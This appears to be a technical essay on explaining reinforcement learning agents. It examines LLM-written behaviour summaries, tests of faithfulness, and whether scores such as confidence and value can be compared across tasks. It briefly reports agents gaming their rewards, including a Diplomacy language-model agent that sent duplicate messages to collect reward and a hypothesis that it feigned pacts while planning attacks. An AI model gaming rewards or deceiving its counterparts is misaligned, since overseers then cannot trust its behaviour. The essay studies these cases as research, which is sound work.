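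The latest version appeared in May 2026 under the title *From Actions to Words*. It adds Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft, and two agents that play it, bringing the total to nine agents. It also increases the randomness of the sampling, which should make the candidates differ more.

The largest change is a way of handling long logs, since even one Crafter episode can exceed the amount of text the model can process at once. The program splits such a log into parts, summarises each part, then summarises the summaries, and repeats this if the result is still too long. This may lose patterns that occur rarely but regularly. If an agent makes the same fatal mistake once in each of ten parts, every intermediate summary might omit it as a one-off, and the final summary would then not mention it.

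### Task knowledge in the captions and the prompt

The MiniGrid captioner uses rules to name the visible objects and give their positions relative to the agent. For Crafter, the team extended it to cover the agent's inventory, health and stamina, nearby resources and threats, and the achievements unlocked so far. Each addition reflected a decision about what matters in Crafter. *From Actions to Words* lists reliance on domain-specific captioners as a limitation.

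The prompt contains task knowledge too. In the Unlock environment, the agent has to pick up a key and open a door. The prompt includes this goal, the six possible actions, the 70-step limit and a question about how efficiently the agent deals with keys and doors. Other requests, such as those for recurring patterns and differences between episodes, would suit any task. The team arrived at this list by trial and error. Their first prompt requested only a description of the agent's behaviour, and the results were generic and shallow. General knowledge was evidently not enough until the team specified what to look for.

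Such requests can produce apparent findings. The prompt asks the model to work out the agent's field of vision and how it affects decisions. One of the Unlock agents could see only a three-by-three square, and the model wrote that this agent's immediate field of vision heavily influences its decisions. The model wrote almost the same sentence about the goal-directed agent, which had a much wider view, and inferred that that agent's range of perception was limited. The statement may be true of both agents, but it doesn't distinguish the short-sighted one.

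The five MiniGrid environments have different goals and hazards, but one style of captioner works for all of them because each is a small grid of named objects. The results support the claim that a language model can describe several tasks within one kind of world. They provide little evidence that it could do so for a robot arm, whose state is a list of joint angles. Crafter is more demanding, but it is also a two-dimensional world of named objects, and one of its two agents acts at random.

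### Comparison with six experts

Six graduate students who had trained reinforcement learning agents each watched a 120-second video per agent and wrote their own summaries. The researchers then split every summary into key points of one claim each and compared the points by hand. A full match scored 1, a partial match 0.5 and no match 0.

Recall measures how much of the experts' accounts the generated summary covers. For $m$ experts, where $\mathcal{K}_j$ is the set of points from expert $j$ and $\mathcal{K}_{\text{LLM}}$ is the set from the language model,

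$$\text{Recall}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}_j|}\sum_{k\in\mathcal{K}_j}\max_{k'\in\mathcal{K}_{\text{LLM}}}\text{match}(k,k').$$

If an expert made five points and the summary matched three fully and one partially, recall for that expert would be 3.5 out of 5, or 0.7. Precision is the share of the generated points that experts accept. To measure it, the experts also judged points they had not made themselves. The printed formula would give full credit to a claim if any expert accepted it, but the results are averages of each expert's separate score, which is stricter.

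| Agent | Mean recall | Range of recall across experts | Mean precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock, goal-directed | 0.687 | 0.500–0.917 | 0.864 |
| Unlock, short-sighted | 0.878 | 0.800–1.000 | 0.839 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 0.739 | 0.583–0.833 | 0.769 |
| Lava Gap | 0.794 | 0.667–0.929 | 0.811 |
| Red-Blue Doors | 0.871 | 0.857–0.900 | 0.834 |
| Crossing | 0.914 | 0.750–1.000 | 0.795 |
| Crafter, resource collector | 0.931 | 0.917–0.938 | 0.871 |
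| Crafter, random | 0.902 | 0.778–1.000 | 0.929 |

The overall averages are 0.840 for recall and 0.839 for precision, up from 0.814 and 0.819 before Crafter was added. Three of the printed means don't match the individual scores beside them (for example, recall for Crossing should be 0.889), but correcting them leaves both overall averages at about 0.84. *From Actions to Words* describes recall and precision as consistently above 0.8, which is true of the averages but not of every agent.

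These are good scores for a summary that takes no human effort once the captioner and prompt exist. Still, an expert would probably not fully accept one or two of every ten claims. Recall also depends heavily on the expert. The same summary of the goal-directed agent covered half of one expert's points and 92% of another's.

The study's design probably made agreement easier. The experts received almost the same instructions as the model, including the requests about keys, doors and field of vision, so both wrote about the same topics. The experts also had only a short video as evidence when they judged the model's additional claims. They might have accepted a false claim that sounded sensible, or rejected a true one about something rare in the 50 episodes.

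All three experts rejected a claim that the Crossing agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". The published material contains other errors. The full summary of the goal-directed agent refers to 70 episodes, although the log contained 50, possibly because 70 is the maximum episode length in the prompt. The same summary reports no evidence of the agent getting stuck, but with a success rate of 93%, three or four of the 50 episodes would normally have failed, and a person debugging the agent would want to know about those first.

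*From Actions to Words* also checks claims against performance figures. It supports the claim that the Lava Gap agent "jumps gap consistently" with a success rate of 100% and a mean length of about 11 steps. MiniGrid agents can't jump, though the wording may only be a loose paraphrase. The example still shows that this check is weak, because a perfect success rate is compatible with any way of getting past the lava.

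### Captions from images

Admoni and colleagues suggest replacing the hand-written captioner with a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. SySLLM only proposes this change, so the evidence for it comes from related work.

*Gym-V* (2026) compared agents that learned from images alone with agents that also received captions, in four environments including Minesweeper and a puzzle about finding the longest path. Captions improved learning in all four. In the path puzzle, agents with images alone made little progress, while those with captions quickly came close to the best possible return. The bottleneck was extracting the state from the pixels. A vision-language captioner would have to do this extraction itself, whereas the hand-written MiniGrid captioner reads the objects directly from the simulator.

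*From Foresight to Forethought* (2025) compared generated descriptions of a robot's behaviour with correct ones. Some of the vision-language models worked from predicted images of what the robot would do, while others received the true images, to test whether poor predictions were to blame. Both groups struggled to interpret the behaviour, and the baseline methods often invented details or missed how the gripper touched an object. Vision-language models have improved a great deal since early 2025, so the result is a poor guide to what current ones can do. It still shows that such captions need testing on details of physical contact, because a summariser that receives only text can't detect that a caption has left out a failed grasp.

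Systems without a captioner still rely on people to supply knowledge about the task. Schmid and Frosio (2026), in *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset*, used vision-language models to annotate recordings of a video game without access to its engine, but people had defined the rewards that the models were used to detect. In *AtariBench* (2026), vision-language models play directly from the screen, and all the games share one prompt template, which has a slot for instructions that explain each game's objective and what its actions do. Writing a paragraph per game is little work compared with writing predicates, so the most realistic case for language models is probably that they make task knowledge easy to supply.

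### Traces that are already text

When the agent is itself a language model, its trace is already text and needs no captioner. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained such an agent to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and sometimes betray one another. The transcript of one game is about 50,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). A language model summarized each transcript in about 10,000 tokens, then condensed the summaries from each training batch further. A stronger model read the batch summaries and proposed 14 hypotheses about how the agent had changed, for example that it increasingly turned against Germany.

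Yan and colleagues compared these hypotheses with ones from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Another language model labelled the features and grouped similar ones. Three experts on language models in Diplomacy rated the summariser's hypotheses the most helpful, with an average of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. The grouped features scored 0.85 and the individual features 0.63.

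The next test measured whether a hypothesis helps a reader recognise the change it describes. Language model judges read two 250-token passages, one from early in training and one from late, and had to put them in order with and without the hypothesis. Only 3 of the summariser's 14 hypotheses made a significant difference, compared with 26 of the 29 from grouped features. In a similar study with 32 people, the only summariser hypothesis that improved accuracy was the growing focus on Germany.

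The short passages, which contain about 0.5% of a game, put the summariser at a disadvantage. One of its hypotheses was that the agent proposes pacts while secretly planning to attack the same powers, which nobody could confirm from a few sentences. Yan and colleagues also expect longer passages to help. The failed hypotheses may therefore be true, but the experts' high ratings did not indicate whether people could use them.

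The two methods also found different behaviour. The summariser found broad strategies, while the features revealed habits of speech such as posing as Napoleon. One feature led the researchers to an unintended effect of the reward, which gave the agent 0.02 for each message. The agent learned to send duplicate messages, and then began to write duplicate diary entries, for which it received no reward. A summary that compresses a game to a fifth of its length could easily omit this kind of repetition.

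Text traces bring a further difficulty because they include the agent's own stated reasons, which a summariser may repeat as if they had caused the agent's actions. *Why2Speak* (2026) examines a model that states what type of intervention a situation calls for. Reinforcement learning raised the agreement between its statements and the reference labels from 0.378 to as much as 0.474. The paper warns against treating this as a gain in faithfulness, since the model seems to construct the stated reason as it writes. A stated reason can match the label more often without having any more influence on the decision.

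### Testing whether a description is faithful

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) is about robots that write out their reasoning before they act. It distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which can be assessed from recorded traces alone, from mechanistic faithfulness, which requires an intervention, such as changing a step of the reasoning and checking that the action changes accordingly.

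SySLLM's evaluation is of the first kind, but its summaries contain claims that need the second. The Lava Gap summary describes the agent as consistently avoiding lava, "demonstrating awareness of environmental hazards". The log is evidence that the agent avoids lava, but not that it is aware of the hazard. An agent that had memorised its route through the six-cell grid would leave the same transcript as one that reacts to the lava, so no summariser could distinguish them unless someone moved the lava.

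Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, acknowledges that faithfulness becomes harder to assess as explanations become more abstract and fluent. To measure faithfulness in language models that explain their own decisions, Admoni's more recent work compares the features that drive a decision with those that the explanation emphasises. How closely they matched was largely unrelated to the model's accuracy at its task.

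Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) report the most revealing test for other kinds of agents in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*. They used a simulated rescue mission in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats the victims. They wrote the agents' policies themselves, so they knew the true reason for every action. Under the Rescue policy, agents deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them. Under the Search policy, they explore every room first. In some states both policies choose the same action, and what the agent does next depends on which policy it is following.

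GPT-4 explained the agents' actions from one of three inputs: a description of the task alone, that description plus a sequence of recorded states and actions, or that description plus a path through a decision tree fitted to the agent's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues checked by hand whether each explanation identified the strategy, using 20 samples per condition. The results for the ambiguous states follow.

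| Input besides the task description | Strategy correct, Rescue agents | Strategy correct, Search agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 0% |
| Recorded states and actions | 60% | 0% |
| Decision path | 90% | 90% |

Without the decision path, GPT-4 described the agents as rescuers, because rescuing is the sensible thing to do on a rescue mission. The general knowledge that makes language models attractive as explainers caused this error. The same knowledge makes accuracy on well-behaved agents poor evidence of faithfulness, since the explanations of the Rescue agents were mostly correct even when GPT-4 had no information about their behaviour.

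This matters for SySLLM because most of its agents competently pursue the goal stated in the prompt. Its summaries of the random agents count in its favour, since they describe the behaviour as lacking a strategy rather than inventing one. It also uses dozens of complete episodes, which contain far more evidence than a short sequence of states. But random behaviour is easy to distinguish from sensible behaviour, and an agent that is competent in an unexpected way, like the Search agents, would be a harder case.

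Zhang and colleagues also tested explanations by having GPT-4 predict the agent's next action. After explaining a Search agent's action in an ambiguous state, GPT-4 predicted the next one correctly 90% of the time with the decision path, 30% with the task description alone and 5% with recorded states and actions. Adding the recorded data lowered accuracy, perhaps because it led GPT-4 to commit to the wrong strategy. But the decision path covers only the current choice, so when a Rescue agent was about to complete a goal, accuracy for the next action was 40% with the path, compared with 75% with recorded states and actions.

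In a study with 29 people, the odds of correctly predicting the agent's next action were about 14 times as high with explanations based on the decision path as with those based on recorded states and actions, and four times as high as with no explanation. The explanations from recorded data therefore seem to have been less helpful than no explanation. Yet people showed no significant preference between the two kinds. Some realised that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still liked it because it could have been true of another agent. Participants also could not reliably identify invented facts. Their preferences are a reason for caution about SySLLM's user study, in which most participants preferred its text to HIGHLIGHTS clips.

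The decision tree improves faithfulness by bringing back hand-chosen features. Its conditions refer to rubble and unexplored rooms. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't work on images, and they expect it to fail where the language model lacks the relevant expertise, as it might in neurosurgery.

Language models can also work with existing explanation methods. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to match a user's question to a suitable tool, run it and put the result into words. The tool might calculate which variables mattered most, or what would have happened after a different action. The facts then come from a calculation, though the wording can still misrepresent them.

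*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) makes textual explanations testable. Its method generates explanations with a language model, uses clustering to find the conditions that occur most often, and converts the result into rules that a computer can run. The rules performed satisfactorily on certain tasks. Running them exposes explanations that are too vague to act on, which a reader might have accepted. But good performance doesn't prove that the rules describe the agent. In the rescue mission, rules for Rescue might save the victims as well as a Search agent does and still be the wrong explanation of the Search agent's behaviour.

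## Whether a score means the same thing in two environments

Unlike a summary that mentions task-specific features such as lava, a generic score seems usable in any environment. The confidence formula uses no game-specific features, and its result always lies between −1 and 1. If such scores were comparable across environments, one operator could supervise a warehouse robot and a trading agent with a single rule, such as "step in when confidence falls below 0".

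Sequeira and Gervasio provide the best data for testing this idea, because they calculated their scores for three very different agents and compared the averages.

### Three agents and their average scores

Besides the Breakout agent, Sequeira and Gervasio trained one agent to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and another to fight a battle in StarCraft II. The Hopper agent observes 11 positions and velocities and applies a torque at each of three joints. The StarCraft agent commands an army that must destroy a building at the far end of the map and can capture other buildings on the way to gain tanks or aircraft. The aircraft are decisive because they can fly over obstacles and the building's defenders can't shoot them down. The researchers deliberately left all three agents suboptimal and recorded 1,000 traces of each.

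| | Breakout | Hopper | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Q-learning with a distribution of returns, 2 million steps | soft actor-critic with learned models of the robot's movement, 150,000 steps | V-trace, which learns a policy and a value estimate |
| Actions | 4 | 3 continuous torques | one order for each of 4 unit types |
| Performance | return of 110 ± 143 | return of 3,415 ± 105 | building destroyed in 36% of traces |
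| Number of scores | 6 | 10 | 13 |
| Mean confidence | low | about −0.8 | about 0 |
| Mean value score | negative | above 0.5 | negative |

The number of scores an agent has doesn't reliably show how many kinds of analysis it allows. Only Hopper supports all seven kinds, and it has ten scores because confidence is also scored for each joint. Breakout lacks familiarity. StarCraft lacks familiarity and stochasticity, but its other five analyses produce 13 scores because confidence and riskiness are scored separately for each unit type.

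Differences in mean confidence between environments don't match differences in performance. The Hopper agent performs well and consistently, yet its mean confidence is close to the bottom of the scale. The StarCraft agent has a mean confidence in the middle of the scale, although it lost its whole army in 25% of traces and ran out of time in another 39%. An operator who stepped in whenever confidence fell below 0 would keep interrupting the Hopper agent even though it was doing its task well.

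Sequeira and Gervasio attribute the difference to the structure of the tasks. Breakout and Hopper are cyclic, and for much of each cycle it hardly matters what the agent does. Moving the paddle, for example, affects the game only when the ball arrives. The battle is more strategic, so the agent has to learn more precisely which order to give.

The Hopper traces support part of this explanation. Confidence in controlling the foot joint peaks at about 0.3 as the robot prepares to jump, and is lowest in mid-air, where the foot has little effect. But this pattern within one task doesn't establish why the averages differ between tasks. Each task had one agent, and each agent had a different learning algorithm and a different kind of action, any of which could have produced the difference. Sequeira and Gervasio also take low confidence in Hopper to mean that the choice is unimportant, although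 they introduced it as a sign that an agent may need help.

### Actions the agent never takes

Confidence is 1 minus twice the normalised entropy, and normalising means dividing by the logarithm of the number of available actions. Suppose an agent has two actions and takes them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy is

$$-0.9\ln 0.9-0.1\ln 0.1\approx 0.325,$$

and the confidence is $1-2\times 0.325/\ln 2\approx 0.06$. Now add two actions that the agent never takes. The entropy stays the same, but the divisor becomes $\ln 4$ and the confidence rises to about 0.53. With 200 actions, as in the driving study by Huang and colleagues, it would be 0.88. The agent behaves identically in all three cases.

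The evenness measure that Sequeira and Gervasio used in 2020 has the same property, because it also divides by the logarithm of the number of available actions, including any the agent never uses. This did no harm in their study of Frogger, where every agent had the same four moves, but it becomes a problem when the tasks have different sets of actions.

Duplicate actions have the opposite effect. In Breakout, "fire" launches the ball but does nothing while the ball is in play, so it then has the same effect as not moving. An agent that chose between these two actions at random would keep the paddle still, but its confidence would be 0, compared with 1 if it always chose the same one.

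Even a confidence of 0, the middle of the scale, means different things in different environments. It implies an entropy of $\tfrac12\ln n$, the same as a random choice among $\sqrt n$ equally likely actions. Breakout has four actions, so $\sqrt n$ is 2. In StarCraft, each unit type can move to nine locations, do nothing, or attack at least one type of enemy. That makes at least 11 actions, so $\sqrt n$ is at least 3.3. An agent with a confidence of 0 therefore acts more randomly in StarCraft than in Breakout.

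Hopper's torques are continuous, so its score of −0.8 comes from a different formula than StarCraft's score of 0. Nobody has established that equal scores from the two formulas indicate equal certainty.

### Randomness chosen in training

Hopper's training algorithm also affects its confidence, because soft actor-critic rewards an agent for acting randomly. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced the algorithm, reports that the size of the rewards controls how random the policy becomes and has to be tuned for each task.

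Newer versions usually adjust the weight on randomness automatically. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the algorithm raises the weight when the policy's entropy is below a chosen target and lowers it when the entropy is above the target. The usual target is minus the number of action dimensions, which would be −3 for Hopper; entropy can be negative for continuous actions. If torques run from −1 to 1, an entropy of −1 per joint corresponds to a uniform distribution over an interval of width $e^{-1}\approx 0.37$, a little under a fifth of the range.

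If the Hopper agent had such a target, the target would largely determine its average randomness. More training could then improve its hopping without raising its average confidence much. Confidence could still show where in the cycle the agent is more precise, since the target applies to the average over states.

*Decoupling regularization from the action space* (2024) describes the same rule for setting the target. Under this rule, the problem with unused actions also occurs when actions are continuous. If an engineer adds a fourth joint that moves nothing, the target falls to −4, but the agent can choose the useless torque at random from the full range without losing reward, which contributes an entropy of $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. The other three joints then need a total of only −4.69, or −1.56 each if they share it equally. Adding the useless joint therefore narrows the interval over which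 each useful torque varies from about 0.37 to 0.21.

### Multiplying the rewards

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant multiplies every value, Q-value gap and temporal-difference error by the same constant, so HIGHLIGHTS would still rank an agent's moments in the same order.

Differences in scale can cause problems even within one game if the agents have different rewards. In the Frogger study, most agents lost 200 points for dying in the river, but one lost 10,000. A value-gap threshold that suited the other agents could mark almost every state near the river as important for that one. Sequeira and Gervasio allow either a threshold or a fixed number of top-ranked states when selecting moments by visit frequency. For value gaps, it would be safer to take a fixed number of top-ranked states separately for each agent.

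Rescaling can also change confidence. The Breakout agent learned Q-values, so a program has to convert them into probabilities before it can calculate an entropy. Sequeira and Gervasio don't specify their conversion, but the usual one is the softmax:

$$p(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}.$$

On the ledge of the six-cell grid, the Q-values are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and −1. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.35, 0.32, 0.29 and 0.05, which give a confidence of −0.78. Multiplying all rewards by ten would raise the confidence to −0.22, and multiplying them by a hundred would raise it to 1.00. The agent always goes right in all three cases, because it picks the action with the highest Q-value.

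Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to the rewards leave which quantities unchanged. Rescaling the rewards preserves the set of optimal policies. In general it doesn't preserve policies that choose actions by a softmax with a fixed temperature, or those that maximise reward plus an entropy bonus with a fixed weight. Agents with these policies behave less randomly when rewards grow, whereas for a Q-learner like the one in the grid, only the score changes.

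Stochasticity also depends on the scale of the rewards, though less obviously. The Breakout agent represents the return of each action as a distribution over 51 fixed values from −10 to 10, spaced 0.4 apart. If every action has an equal chance of returning 0 or 0.4, the dispersion is 0.02 and the stochasticity score is −0.92. Multiplying the rewards by ten makes the returns 0 or 4 and raises the score to −0.2. Multiplying the original rewards by 25 raises it to its maximum of 1. The score rises because the two possible returns are further apart within the fixed range, even though they remain equally likely.

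For Hopper, the stochasticity score measures the spread in what the learned models predict the robot will observe next, which is a different kind of uncertainty from the one the other agent's score measures. Sequeira and Gervasio take both agents' scores of below 0.5 as confirmation that the environments are very deterministic, but 0.5 is in the upper half of a scale that starts at −1.

### Rewards for partial progress

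Designers often add rewards for partial progress because a reward that comes only at the end of a task is hard to learn from. These added rewards can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts how researchers rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for moving towards its goal but did not punish it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

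Ng, Harada and Russell found a safe way to add such rewards in 1999, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and changes the reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$r'=r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The agent receives the potential of a state on arrival and gives it back on leaving. Over a run of $N$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel and the return changes by

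$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero where the run ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. For any policy, therefore,

$$V'(s)=V(s)-\Phi(s),\qquad Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s).$$

Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action and all the Q-value gaps stay the same. The temporal-difference error doesn't change either:

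$$r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\bigl(V(s')-\Phi(s')\bigr)-\bigl(V(s)-\Phi(s)\bigr)=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s).$$

State values do change, which affects any explanation based on their highs and lows. Suppose a designer gives the ledge, one of the three cells on the finished agent's route through the grid, a potential of 1.5 and every other cell 0. Moving from the corner to the ledge now earns a reward of 1.35, and the final move to the goal earns −0.5.

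| Cell | Original value | Potential | New value | Original value score | New value score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | −1 | 0.87 |
| corner | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.05 | 1 |
| ledge | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −1 |

The ledge has changed from a local maximum to a local minimum, and the corner is now the maximum. A summary of "favourable situations" would therefore show a different cell, even though the agent still goes up, right, right and the gap on the ledge is still 2. Normalising doesn't help, because the ledge moves from the top of the value scale to the bottom.

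These results hold only if the potential depends only on the state, the shaping uses the task's own discount factor, and the value estimates are accurate. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows why the potential must also be zero wherever a run ends. In its example, an agent chooses between two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent receives $1000\gamma$ for the first and $100+10\gamma$ for the second, so it prefers the state with no reward whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99. The same condition applies when a time limit stops the run, so a state's potential must be zero in a run that stops there, even if it is not zero in a run that continues.

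Klassen points out that a potential equal to the optimal value function would make every optimal value zero, which would make learning easy. But there would then be no distinct maxima or minima to show, and computing the value score would require dividing zero by zero. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) moves closer to this case by using the agent's current value estimates as the potential, because designing a good potential by hand requires knowledge of the task.

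The StarCraft agent also earned rewards for partial progress. It gained reward for destroying enemies and acquiring units, and lost reward when its units died, each in proportion to the units' cost. These rewards resemble potential-based shaping with army strength as the potential, although Sequeira and Gervasio don't present them that way. The agent's value estimates therefore depend partly on what the designers counted as progress. If they had rewarded only the destruction of the main building, an agent that fought in exactly the same way could have had a different value profile.

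### What normalising costs

Putting every score on the same scale removes some of these problems and creates others. Rescaling does not affect the value score, but because the score's end points come from the agent's own traces, it no longer measures how well the agent is doing in absolute terms.

Suppose one agent's estimates at four moments are 10, 10, 10 and 9, and another's in the same task are 10, 10, 10 and 20. The second agent's estimates are at least as high as the first's at every moment. But its mean value score is −0.5, while the first agent's is 0.5, because its one high estimate makes the other three low by comparison.

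Something similar probably happened in StarCraft. Sequeira and Gervasio attribute Hopper's high mean value to its good performance. They report that the StarCraft agent values situations highly only when it has the aircraft, which is rare. Those situations set the top of its scale and lower the average score of the others. An agent that never learned to use aircraft might have a higher mean score because its scale would not include those situations.

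A fixed reference would be better. For example, the scale could run from a random policy's return to an expert's, but this would require finding or training an expert for each task. Agents in the same task with the same rewards could share a range taken from their pooled traces, but adding another agent could then change the other agents' scores.

Incongruity divides the temporal-difference error by the range of rewards, so rescaling the rewards doesn't affect it. Shaping can, because it can change the smallest and largest rewards. If the goal in the grid unexpectedly gave no reward, the error would be the same with or without the potential on the ledge. But with shaping, rewards run from −2.5 to 1.35, so the score for this surprise shrinks from −0.5 to −0.26.

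Averaging incongruity also hides how random the rewards are. If the value estimates are accurate, positive and negative errors cancel out. For example, when an action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, its value is 0.5 and the errors are −0.5 and 0.5, so their mean is 0. Sequeira and Gervasio attribute the mean incongruity of about 0 in all three agents to the lack of randomness in the rewards, but the mean could be 0 even if the rewards were random. The mean absolute error would be more informative.

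Familiarity compares the predictions of several models, and its lowest possible score depends on how many there are. When $K$ models disagree completely, the score is $-1+2/K$, which is 0 for two models and −0.8 for ten. The units of the observations can matter too. For models that make single predictions, the toolkit uses cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors. The predictions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at the maximum distance of 1. If both models also correctly predict a third number, 10, the distance falls to about 0.01, although they still disagree just as much about the first two. Only Hopper had a familiarity score, so neither problem could show up in the three-agent comparison.

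### The learning algorithm behind a gap

Agents trained with different algorithms may not have comparable gaps even if their task and rewards are identical. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) presents learning rules that widen the gap in value between the best action and the others while preserving the best policy. These rules are meant to make small estimation errors less likely to lead the agent to the wrong action.

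One such rule, advantage learning, subtracts $\alpha(V(s)-Q(s,a))$ from the usual update. The subtraction is zero for the best action and larger for worse ones. As *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (2022) reports, the gap between the best action and any other eventually becomes

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\bigl(V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)\bigr),$$

where the star marks the true optimal values. With $\alpha=0.9$, the gap on the ledge would be 20 instead of 2, but the lava would be no more dangerous. All gaps grow by the same factor, so the ranking of moments survives. Other rules offer less assurance. *Increasing the Action Gap* proves that a rule can preserve the best policy even if the values of inferior actions never settle. A gap measured from the worst action could then depend on when training stopped.

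The two riskiness formulas can give conflicting results even for the same agent. The Q-value gap is much larger on the ledge than in the corner, but the action-probability formula would give both cells the maximum score of 1, because the finished agent always goes right in both. For Hopper, a program can't list the possible torques to find the second most probable or the worst, and Sequeira and Gervasio don't specify what they used instead.

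### Ranking within a task and comparing across tasks

We can summarize the effects of changing the rewards, assuming that the value estimates are accurate and the potential meets the conditions above.

| Score | Every reward multiplied by a constant | Potential-based shaping | Other influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value gap | multiplied by the constant | unchanged | learning rule |
| Temporal-difference error | multiplied by the constant | unchanged | errors in the value estimates |
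| Incongruity | unchanged | can change with the reward range | rare large rewards |
| Value | unchanged | can change | range of the agent's own estimates |
| Goal conduciveness | unchanged | can change | the same range, and the duration of a step |
| Confidence | can change | unchanged | number of actions, entropy bonus |
| Riskiness | depends on the formula | unchanged | learning algorithm |
| Stochasticity, from returns | can change | unchanged if returns stay within the fixed range | choice of that range |
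| Familiarity | unchanged | unchanged | number of models, units of observation |

Q-value gaps and temporal-difference errors are the safest choices for ranking the moments of one agent in one task, since neither change alters their order. Confidence also works well within a task if the available actions don't vary. Value and goal conduciveness can rank moments too, but only by the reward still to come under a particular reward function. Adding rewards for partial progress may reverse that ranking.

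The earlier StarCraft study by Sequeira and colleagues shows how confidence can be informative within a task. Mean confidence was −0.37 in a group of traces where the army gained tanks and then wandered around, and 0.36 in a group where it gained aircraft and destroyed the main building. This difference of 0.73 is almost as large as the one between the StarCraft and Hopper agents. But the learning algorithm, possible orders and rewards were the same for both groups, so the difference must come from the situations the agent faced. Sequeira and colleagues infer that the agent had not learned well what to do with tanks. Riskiness added little, since its mean was within 0.13 of mean confidence in all seven groups.

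None of the seven scores, as published, supports the claim that an agent in one task is more confident, more at risk or better off than an agent in another. The most promising fix is to change the confidence score for discrete actions so that it reports $e^H$ instead of dividing the entropy $H$ by $\ln n$. $e^H$ is the number of equally likely actions that would be just as unpredictable. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 1.38 however many unused actions there are. The new score would still count duplicate actions separately, and it would be fair to compare only agents whose training encouraged randomness equally.

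Ranks avoid the problem of units, since "among the 5% of moments with the largest gaps" means the same thing in every environment. But every agent has such a 5%, even one that is never in danger. A more useful comparison would test what each score predicts. One could measure, separately in Hopper and in StarCraft, how much more often low confidence precedes a failure than high confidence does. These results would be comparable even though the scores are not, and an operator could use them to set a threshold for each task.

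## Where task knowledge returns in pipelines called domain-agnostic

If a generic score needs a separate threshold for each task, somebody has to know the task before the score is useful. Published pipelines contain many more choices that require task knowledge, usually described with the experiments rather than in the formulas. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) conclude that their framework is domain-independent because the data it analyses don't depend on the learning scenario. Visit counts, action frequencies and values are types of data that don't depend on the scenario, but someone has to decide what a state is before a program can count visits to it.

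### Four features and a score in Frogger

Sequeira and Gervasio tested the framework on Frogger, a video game in which a frog crosses a road full of cars and then a river, on logs, to reach the lilypads at the top of the screen. They gave the agents four features, one for each direction, instead of the screen image. Each feature had six possible values: empty, water, car, log, lilypad or the edge of the board, so there were at most $6^4=1{,}296$ states. Their best agent took about 288 steps in each of 2,000 test games, an average of more than 400 visits per possible state. If the states had been screen images, few would have recurred.

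The researchers also chose how far each agent could see. The best agent detected cars up to 60 pixels away in its own lane, while the "high-vision" agent detected them up to 140 pixels away. A car 100 pixels to the right therefore registers as "car" for the high-vision agent but not the best agent, so the same moment in the game can be a common state for one and a rare state for the other. The researchers tuned the best agent's range by experiment and deliberately gave the high-vision agent an unsuitable range, because they needed agents with known flaws. That is a good reason to design the states by hand, but the visit counts still depend on the design.

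The four features leave out the game's level, even though cars and logs move faster at higher levels. The encoding therefore doesn't distinguish level 1 from level 5, so a state doesn't count as rare merely because the agent seldom reaches its level.

The level partly returns through the rule for choosing varied clips. The framework needs a distance $d$ between 0 and 1 that is relevant to the task, and from $k+1$ candidate clips it keeps the $k$ that maximise

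$$\max_{i\neq j} d(s_i,s_j)\times\min_{i\neq j} d(s_i,s_j).$$

For Frogger, Sequeira and Gervasio used the difference in game score as the distance between clips, to show behaviour at different stages of the game. Suppose four clips have rescaled scores of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. The largest distance is 1 and the smallest is 0.3, so their product is 0.3. If two clips had the same score, the product would be 0, even if one showed the frog on the road and the other showed it on the river. The rule does nothing to ensure that viewers see every part of the board, although the user study asked them how the agents coped in each part.

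The initial value estimates are a less visible choice. The best agent and the high-vision agent started with an estimate of 5,000 for every action, equal to the reward for reaching a lilypad, to encourage them to explore. Untried actions keep that estimate, so a barely explored state could qualify as a local maximum and appear in the summary as a favourable situation. The agent that feared water started from 0, but its untried actions can mislead in the same way. It reached no lilypads and every other reward was negative, so untried actions look better than those it has tried.

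### How many clusters to show

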